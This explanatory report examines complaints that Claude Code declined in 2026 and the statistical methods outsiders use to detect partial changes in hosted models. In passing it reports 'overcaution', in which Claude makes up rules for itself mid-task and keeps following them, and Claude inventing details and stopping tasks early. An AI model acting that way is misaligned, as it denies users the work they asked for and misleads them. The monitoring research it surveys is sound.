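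Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team (bcherny on Hacker News) thanked her for the analysis but disputed part of it. Claude Code had stopped showing the model's reasoning by default, so transcripts stored on a user's computer no longer contained it. Someone analysing them might wrongly conclude that the model had stopped reasoning. This is a good objection to any measurement of how much Claude reasoned, but it doesn't explain a change in how often Claude read files before editing them, because that is measured from the record of tool calls.

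Cherny also defended medium effort as the best balance for most users. When a user reported hasty work even at high effort, he asked for a feedback ID so that the team could check whether there was a problem "or if it's within variance". He needed a feedback ID or something similar because of the privacy limits. Another user, JamesSwift, then supplied five conversations, and Cherny read them all.

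Their effort setting had been high throughout. Cherny suspected "adaptive thinking", a mode in which the model decides how long to reason at each turn. Claude hadn't reasoned at all in the turns where it invented details, such as a version number for a payment service, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny suggested turning the mode off. JamesSwift tried that and still got poor results, though another user reported a huge improvement.

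A user picked the five conversations because they went badly, so they can't show how common the problem was, but they were reason enough to investigate a complaint that might have been dismissed as ordinary variation. Laurenzo dated the decline to February. Anthropic had made adaptive thinking the default on February 9, almost a month before the first of the three changes it later blamed, and didn't mention it in its explanation. Adaptive thinking may therefore have been a fourth cause, but hidden reasoning or ordinary variation could also explain why she saw a decline so early.

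Other outside measurements are inconclusive. Dave Kennedy, head of the security company TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. Anthropic's evaluation showed a 3% drop, but the two figures combine different things, so they can't be compared directly. The security company Veracode found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of programming tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1. This compares two models, so it doesn't show whether Claude Code declined in March.

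If a fault affects 0.8% of requests, engineers should still expect a normal overall score, so that score is almost no evidence against an individual complaint. Staff could honestly report that their tests looked fine and still be wrong to suggest that the user had caused the problem. Rajesh Jethwa, an engineering executive quoted by LeadDev, argues that companies should acknowledge that they are investigating even before they know the cause. Anthropic could easily have done so, since by its own account it began looking into the reports in early March.

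### Did Anthropic ever make Claude worse on purpose?

Anthropic has twice denied intentionally degrading its models. Its 2025 denial covered only degradation because of demand, time of day or server load. In April 2026, it wrote more broadly, "We never intentionally degrade our models."

Many users suspected that Anthropic was rationing computing power. The company told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure, particularly at peak hours. That would be a reason to ration, but it doesn't show that Anthropic did. All three changes to Claude Code were meant to save time or reduce the amount of text the model had to process or write, so pressure to be efficient may have contributed to all of them. But the deletion bug was a coding mistake, and Anthropic's tests had given it no reason to expect harm from the length limit.

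The lower default effort is harder to judge, because Anthropic knew it would make results slightly worse. The model didn't change and users could raise the setting, so the denial is accurate if it refers only to the model. But a user who judged by the answers could reasonably call the change a deliberate reduction in quality.

A stronger counterexample came two months after the April statement, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and secretly restricted some requests about research on language models, according to Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026). The restrictions could change Claude's answer without any explanation to the user. Anthropic meant them to stop competitors from using Fable 5 to build rival models, which the terms of service already prohibited. It withdrew them on June 10, two days after introducing them. *Anthropic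 backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* (Dent, 2026) covered the reversal the next day.

The restrictions don't contradict the narrower denial from 2025, because they had nothing to do with demand or server load, but they do mean that outsiders can't treat the broader denial as a guarantee. The effect would also have looked like a fault that hit only some users. A researcher training a language model could have got poor help from Fable 5 while a colleague building a website noticed nothing. A test designed to find accidental faults might not have flagged this, because Anthropic intended it.

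Edwin Arbus, an Anthropic executive, later said that hiding the restrictions was a mistake, but denied that the company had trained Claude to sabotage anyone's work. Anthropic said it would instead notify users when it blocks or redirects a request. Arbus attributed some of the other complaints to "overcaution", in which Claude makes up extra rules for itself during a long task and keeps following them after they stop being useful. Anthropic found this in Fable 5 and Opus 5.5, and in its internal work. Until it has a fix, the company advises users to ask Claude to review its self-imposed rules and drop those it no longer needs.

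## Can outsiders detect a fault that reaches only some requests?

Outsiders can quite cheaply detect a change to a hosted model that affects every user. But the published methods would probably have missed Claude's routing error of August 2025, because they mostly compare averages and a monitor normally sends its requests from one account. OpenAI's configuration labels are closer to what a tester needs because they mark individual replies, but they don't show whether a reply was good.

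### Comparing samples of answers

In 2024, Gao, Liang and Guestrin introduced Model Equality Testing, which checks whether a company that hosts an openly available model really runs the published version. The tester sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then measures how far apart the two sets of answers are with a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

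$$\text{MMD}^2=\overline{k(x,x')}+\overline{k(y,y')}-2\,\overline{k(x,y)}$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are answers from the service, $y$ and $y'$ are answers from the copy, $k$ is the similarity of two answers, and the bars are averages. The test measures similarity by how many character positions match. If both sources run the same model, answers are as similar across sources as within each source, so the result is close to zero. To see whether a result could be due to chance, the tester shuffles all the answers into two random groups several hundred times and counts how often these groups differ as much as the original two.

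Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, proposed a more sensitive test. The tester sends each prompt to the service once and to the trusted copy 100 times, then scores every answer by how unusual its tokens are for the copy. At each step, the copy ranks all possible next tokens, and the score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens in the answer. An answer with ranks 1, 1 and 4 scores $(\ln 1+\ln 1+\ln 4)/3\approx0.46$. If the service runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to land anywhere among the 100 others, so over $n$ prompts its percentiles should spread evenly between 0 and 1. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far they depart from that:

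$$\omega^2=\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(p_k-\frac{k-0.5}{n}\right)^2+\frac{1}{12n}$$

where $p_1$ is the lowest percentile, $p_2$ the next lowest, and so on up to $p_n$.

To imitate a company that secretly saves money on some requests, Zhu and colleagues replaced a share $q$ of the answers with answers from a quantized model, which stores its numbers with fewer bits. Each trial used 100 prompts from real conversations and answers of at most 30 tokens. They ran 500 trials at each share to measure the test's power, which is its chance of detecting the substitution. They summarised the results as the area under the power curve from $q=0$ to $q=100\%$. A test that always detected any substitution would score 1, and one that did no better than its 5% false-alarm rate would score 0.05.

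| Substitute | Area, rank test | Area, MMD | Rough share at which the rank test starts to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 | 38% |
| Mistral-7B, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 | 44% |
| Gemma-2-9B, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 | 64% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 | 91% |
| Mistral-7B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 | Never |
| Gemma-2-9B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 | Never |

The last column converts the area into a threshold $q^*$ by assuming that power jumps from 5% to 100% at a single share of substituted requests, which makes the area $0.05q^*+(1-q^*)$. Real power curves rise gradually, so the thresholds are only rough guides. The test did much better when the substitute was a model with a hidden instruction to ignore its safety rules, but the thresholds calculated this way were still about 11% to 15%. At its worst, Claude's routing error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, but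 for weeks it affected only about 0.8%.

#### Why small shares are so hard to see

Zhu and colleagues also prove that the number of prompts the test needs is inversely proportional to the squared distance between the two distributions of percentiles. This has a harsh consequence for partial faults. If healthy servers give evenly spread percentiles and faulty ones give some other distribution $G$, a service with a share $q$ of faulty answers has the distribution $(1-q)r+qG(r)$. Its squared distance from an even spread is

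$$\int_0^1\big[(1-q)r+qG(r)-r\big]^2dr=q^2\int_0^1\big[G(r)-r\big]^2dr$$

so a fault that affects a tenth of the requests takes about a hundred times as many prompts to detect. The squared MMD shrinks by the same factor.

A test for output that healthy servers never produce, such as the Thai greeting in an English answer, scales far better because it only needs to reach a faulty server once. The next table assumes that every request is routed independently and that the rank test would need 100 prompts to detect a complete replacement.

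| Share of faulty answers | Prompts for the rank test | Prompts for a 95% chance of seeing one faulty answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 1 |
| 16% | About 3,900 | 18 |
| 0.8% | About 1.6 million | 373 |

Most faults don't produce such a clear sign. A healthy server can also produce weak code, so the tester usually has to rely on the middle column.

Both tests also compare the service with a trusted copy of the model. Outsiders can test companies that host Llama or Mistral this way, but they have no copy of Claude or GPT-6. Without a copy, an MMD test can still compare a service's answers with its earlier ones, but the rank test can't be used because it needs the copy's rankings of tokens.

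A positive result doesn't necessarily mean the answers are worse. When Zhu and colleagues tested Mistral on Hugging Face's service, the MMD test was positive in every trial because a missing space at the start of each answer shifted every character by one position. After they restored the space, the test was positive in only 21% of trials.

### Tracking token probabilities

Some services return the model's log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the most likely tokens. These contain much more information than the token the service picked. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, used them to monitor a service by sending only the letter "x" and receiving one token in reply.

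The log-probabilities fluctuate between identical requests because of rounding, so the method averages them. For each of the $m$ tokens that appear in the lists, it compares the average log-probability in two periods, $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$:

$$S=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)}-\bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

The researchers tested this on 290 slightly changed versions of five small open models. Some changes were tiny, such as one further training step on a single conversation. The table shows the chance that each method gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one (guessing would give 50%), and the yearly cost of hourly monitoring at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices.

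| Method | Chance of ranking the two correctly | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 questions from an algebra benchmark | 87.8% | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 67.0% | $146 |
| Log-probabilities after "x" | 91.5% | $0.14 |

Cost matters because a fault may last only days, so outsiders have to test often to catch it. An earlier project, DailyBench, ran a benchmark on five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

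Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints (models as offered by particular companies) from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes at seven providers, 34 of them in open models, whose users might expect more stability. They found none in the 19 OpenAI endpoints. When the researchers asked some of the companies about earlier changes, xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius wouldn't give details, so the 37 changes remain suspected.

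The alarm rule was deliberately strict. It compared two neighbouring windows of 24 replies each, and $S$ had to exceed 1.0 and be far above its usual level. If a share $q$ of the replies in the second window came from faulty servers, the averages would move by only $q$ times the full difference. At $q=16\%$, faulty servers would have to shift the typical log-probability by at least 6.25 to trigger the alarm, changing the token's probability by a factor of more than 500. At 0.8%, most windows of 24 wouldn't contain any faulty replies.

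A tester could use the same data to detect partial faults better by looking for single replies with unusual log-probabilities, or for two separate clusters of replies, instead of averaging them. The 373 requests in the earlier table would cost less than one cent at GPT-4.1 prices. But replies from healthy servers with different chips might also form clusters, so the tester would still have to find out whether the answers in any cluster are worse.

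Some faults would stay hidden however much an outsider spent on testing. If Anthropic's long-context servers differed only in how they scaled positions in the text, a one-letter prompt would hardly reveal the difference, because it contains almost no distances to distort. The compiler bug that made Claude lose its most likely token occurred while the server was selecting a token, so the model's log-probabilities could have looked normal. Only 23% of the endpoints that answered the researchers through OpenRouter returned log-probabilities. Among companies that make their own closed models, the researchers list xAI and OpenAI, but not Anthropic, as supporting log-probabilities.

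### Prompts on which two tokens tie

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found a cheap test that needs only the text of the replies. It uses "border inputs", prompts for which two or more tokens are practically tied as the model's first choice. Suppose token A leads token B by $\delta$ in the scores that the model converts into probabilities. At temperature $T$, the chance of A is

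$$P(A)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\delta/T}}$$

When A and B are exactly tied, each appears half the time. If a small change to the model puts A ahead by 0.01, the chance of A at a temperature of 1 rises only to 50.25%, too small a difference to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 99.995%. If A had already led by 1, it would appear every time at the low temperature both before and after the change. The researchers prove more generally that as the temperature approaches zero, almost any small change becomes easy to detect on a tied prompt and nearly impossible to detect on any other.

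Exact ties should be extremely rare, but computers round numbers, so near-ties occur often enough to be useful. The researchers send each candidate prompt three times at temperature zero and keep those that get more than one reply, which they call border inputs. About three quarters of 131 commercial endpoints had at least one. To monitor an endpoint, they collect 50 reference replies to each of up to five border inputs, then later send each input three times to see whether the mix of replies has changed.

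Three replies to one prompt would be too few, since two equally likely tokens give the same result three times in a row a quarter of the time. The researchers therefore average the results over the prompts and report a change in a live service only when the difference stays large for at least four days. On the altered open models, with 15 replies per check, the method ranked changed and unchanged models correctly about 90% of the time, at a cost of $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. A version of Model Equality Testing adapted to temperature zero reached 88% at $67 a year.

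In a live trial, the researchers checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them, the replacement of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with an entirely different 14-billion-parameter one. A replacement like that affects every request, so any request the test sends can provide evidence of it.

The paper cites Claude's routing error as a reason to monitor services, but its own monitor would probably have missed the error. Suppose healthy servers return answers A and B equally often, and faulty ones always return A. If 16% of requests reached faulty servers, the service as a whole would return A 58% of the time. Even knowing the healthy split exactly, a tester would need about 300 replies to one prompt to detect that difference reliably, and the monitor collects only 15 a day across all its prompts. The share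 of requests affected by Claude's error was that high for only an hour. At a share of 0.8%, A would appear 50.4% of the time, and the tester would need about 120,000 replies, which the monitor would take 22 years to collect.

The monitor's requests would still have reached faulty servers. If each request were routed independently, 15 replies would include at least one misrouted reply 93% of the time when 16% of requests were misrouted, and 11% of the time when 0.8% were. If the faulty servers ever produced a token that healthy servers never produce, a different rule could report it immediately, but that rule would also react to any harmless difference between machines.

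### OpenAI's configuration labels

An outsider who knew which configuration produced each reply would no longer need to rely on averages. OpenAI's `system_fingerprint` field comes closest to providing this information. Ristea and Mavroudis studied the field to find out whether a finding about a named model can be tied to one particular system, and they showed how many configurations one account can encounter.

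They define a name $i$ as stable over a context $C$, such as a period, a region or a group of users, if it leads to the same configuration $s$ in every case $c$:

$$r(i;c)=s\quad\text{for all } c\in C$$

A model name can therefore be stable for one user over a month but differ between two users on the same afternoon.

The researchers sent 11,600 requests to each of six model names, a total of 69,600, in batches of 100 at temperature zero with a fixed random seed. All the requests came from one American account at a fixed internet address. The researchers kept the settings constant because, according to OpenAI's documentation, the label can depend on the settings as well as on the servers.

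| Model name | Share of the commonest label | Different labels |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | 7.2% | 223 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4o | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |

The labels appear to reflect real differences between systems, since some of them match how OpenAI describes its service. The general name gpt-4o shares 121 labels with the version dated August 2024, which is the version OpenAI says the general name leads to. The two other dated versions of GPT-4o share no labels with any other name in the study.

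A configuration that handled 0.8% of requests would have appeared about 93 times among the 11,600 replies for one name. It would have been far easier to notice there than in any average, but its label would have been one of dozens or hundreds, with nothing to mark it as faulty. A new label suggests that the configuration changed but doesn't show whether the answers got worse.

The log-probability study suggests that many of these changes make little difference. It found no change in gpt-4o-2024-08-06 between June and December 2025, while Ristea and Mavroudis found 129 labels under that name the following spring. The two studies can't settle the matter, because they cover different periods and the log-probability study used a strict alarm rule. But they cast doubt on Ristea and Mavroudis's claim that so much variation is enough to defeat methods that judge a model by its distribution of outputs.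 Ristea and Mavroudis counted labels and did not measure how much the outputs differed.

To find a bad configuration, someone would have to grade the answers and group the grades by label. With the accuracies assumed earlier, 60% on bad servers and 80% on good ones, about 190 graded answers per label would be enough even with 100 labels to compare. Collecting that many for a label that covers 0.8% of replies would take roughly 24,000 graded requests, which is a lot for one user but feasible for a university or a group of companies. OpenAI is phasing out the field, so this method may stop working.

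#### Faults that follow an account

A monitor that uses a single account can't show whether other users are treated differently. When OpenAI moved flagged accounts from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2 in February 2026, a monitor with an unflagged account would have found nothing wrong, no matter how many requests it sent.

Monitoring more accounts makes a fault easier to detect, but outsiders can still easily miss one that affects a small group. Anthropic's head of growth described one change connected with the company's subscription plans as a test on around 2% of new sign-ups (Fortune, 2026). A monitor would need 149 new accounts to have a 95% chance of including at least one from a randomly chosen 2%. It would also have to check each account separately, because an average across all 149 would hide the difference.

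A person who suspects a problem is in a better position because they already have the suspect account. If a company has replaced the model for everything the account sends, $q$ is 100% for that account, and a few border inputs could show that it differs from a control account. But the published monitors work through APIs, while a chat app or coding tool adds its own instructions and may not let the user set the temperature. None of the three Claude Code changes in 2026 affected Anthropic's API, so a monitor using the API would have missed them all.

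### Evidence from users' own logs

Users' logs can show whole sessions of real work in the product that seems to be failing, which short test prompts can't. The most detailed example is Stella Laurenzo's analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files from four software projects. She posted it on GitHub on April 2, 2026, according to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*. A post by benvanik (2026), *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, gives the same figures and describes the method.

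| Measure | January 30 – February 12 | February 13 – March 7 | March 8 – 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to a file that Claude hadn't recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Interruptions by the user per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

Claude wrote the report. A commenter in the Hacker News thread *Issue: Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with Feb updates* found it ironic that Laurenzo had used the tool she was complaining about. Claude's authorship is a reason to check the report's interpretation, but it matters less for simple counts of reads and edits.

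The post also partly answers Boris Cherny's objection that Claude Code no longer stored the model's reasoning in users' transcripts. Each block of reasoning has a signature, a string of characters that remains when the text is hidden. In 7,146 blocks that still had both, the lengths of the signature and the reasoning had a correlation of 0.971. Estimated from signature length, the median block of reasoning fell from about 2,200 characters to about 720 by late February. The logs still contained all the reasoning until March 4, so hiding it can't explain that fall, but the adaptive thinking mode that Anthropic introduced on February 9 could.

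The comparison is weaker than its large totals suggest. The 6.2% in the first period represents 72 edits, so the whole baseline contains only about 1,160 edits, compared with roughly 15,000 in the last period. Claude had deleted most of the January logs. The number of files read per edit fell from 21.8 in the first, incomplete week to 6.3 in the second, so it could more than halve even within the period the post treats as good.

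The user's work also changed. In February, the user ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of a project. In early March, the user ran five to ten or more at a time across ten projects. Claude may need to read less for some of those projects, and a person supervising ten sessions may interrupt for other reasons.

Two of the post's most striking numbers may be misleading. The post reports 173 "stop-hook violations" after March 8 and none before, but the hook is a script that the user wrote in response to this behaviour, to catch phrases such as "good stopping point". If the script wasn't running before March 8, the count of zero is little evidence that the behaviour was absent. The post also reports an 80-fold rise in requests, from 1,498 in February to 119,341 in March. But it counts 5,608 user prompts in February, and each prompt should cause at least one request, so most of February's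 requests are probably missing from the count.

The logs are good evidence that Claude behaved differently in these sessions, and weaker evidence about why. They can't show how many other users experienced the same thing. Comparing calendar periods is a poor way to find a fault that affects only some sessions. For the bug that deleted Claude's reasoning, it would have been better to compare sessions that had been idle for more than an hour with sessions that hadn't, using the same days and projects. The logs run until April 1, so they cover the bug's first week.

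The post also compares times of day, because users suspected that Claude got worse when demand was high. After March 8, the estimated reasoning was shortest at 7 p.m. and 9 p.m. Pacific time, and overall it was 18% shorter outside working hours than during them. The post interprets this uneven pattern as a sign of rationing, but it could equally come from different kinds of work at different hours. The longest estimate, at 1 a.m., is based on only 13 blocks.

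### What companies could disclose

Companies already have much of the information that outsiders try to reconstruct. For example, bcherny could use Anthropic's records to confirm the effort setting of every request in the five conversations he read. The post with the session analysis proposes that the service report the number of reasoning tokens with every reply, even if the reasoning text stays hidden. With that number, its author would not have needed to work from signatures.

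It would also be easy for providers to label each reply clearly with the model that wrote it. The owner of a flagged account would then see a switch to an older model immediately, without statistics. As far as anyone outside Anthropic knows, this label would not have exposed Claude's routing error, because the servers that wrongly received requests were also supposed to run Sonnet 4.

A configuration identifier would fill that gap. An arbitrary code for each server pool would be enough for users to notice that their bad answers shared a code, and it wouldn't have to reveal anything about the company's hardware. The company would have to keep the number of codes small, since 223 labels for one model name are hard to compare, and tell users which kinds of change produce a new code.

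After a fault, only the company can say how many requests and users it affected. The most useful figures would be the share of requests affected in each hour, the share of users with at least one affected request, and how many affected requests those users typically had. Anthropic published parts of the first two for its routing error but not the third.

These disclosures all depend on the company being honest and its records being accurate. Ristea and Mavroudis discuss a stronger option called attestation, which is signed proof of the configuration that produced a reply. The company runs the model inside a protected part of a processor, which records the model's weights and settings at startup. The hardware certifies a signing key tied to that configuration, and the service signs each reply with it. A user can check the signature without seeing the model. A reply from a differently configured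 server would have a different proof, even if only one request in a million went there.

Attestation shows which configuration ran, but that configuration may be faulty. The servers with the compiler bug could have correctly signed every bad reply. Users also have to trust the company to set up the system honestly. Running attestation for a large commercial service would take suitable hardware, a lot of engineering and a system for managing the keys. Ristea and Mavroudis say no such key management system exists yet for AI.

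A zero-knowledge proof goes further, because it can show that a particular model performed the calculation without revealing the model. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues report that one such system, zkLLM, takes several minutes to produce a proof of about 200 kilobytes for a model with 13 billion parameters. Another system, TOPLOC, needs much less computation because it checks a compact fingerprint of the calculation, but it also needs the company's cooperation. A company could reduce the work by proving only a random sample of replies. For a fault that affects 0.8% of requests, it would need 373 proofs to have a 95% chance of including at least one affected reply. At five minutes each, that would take about 31 hours on one machine.
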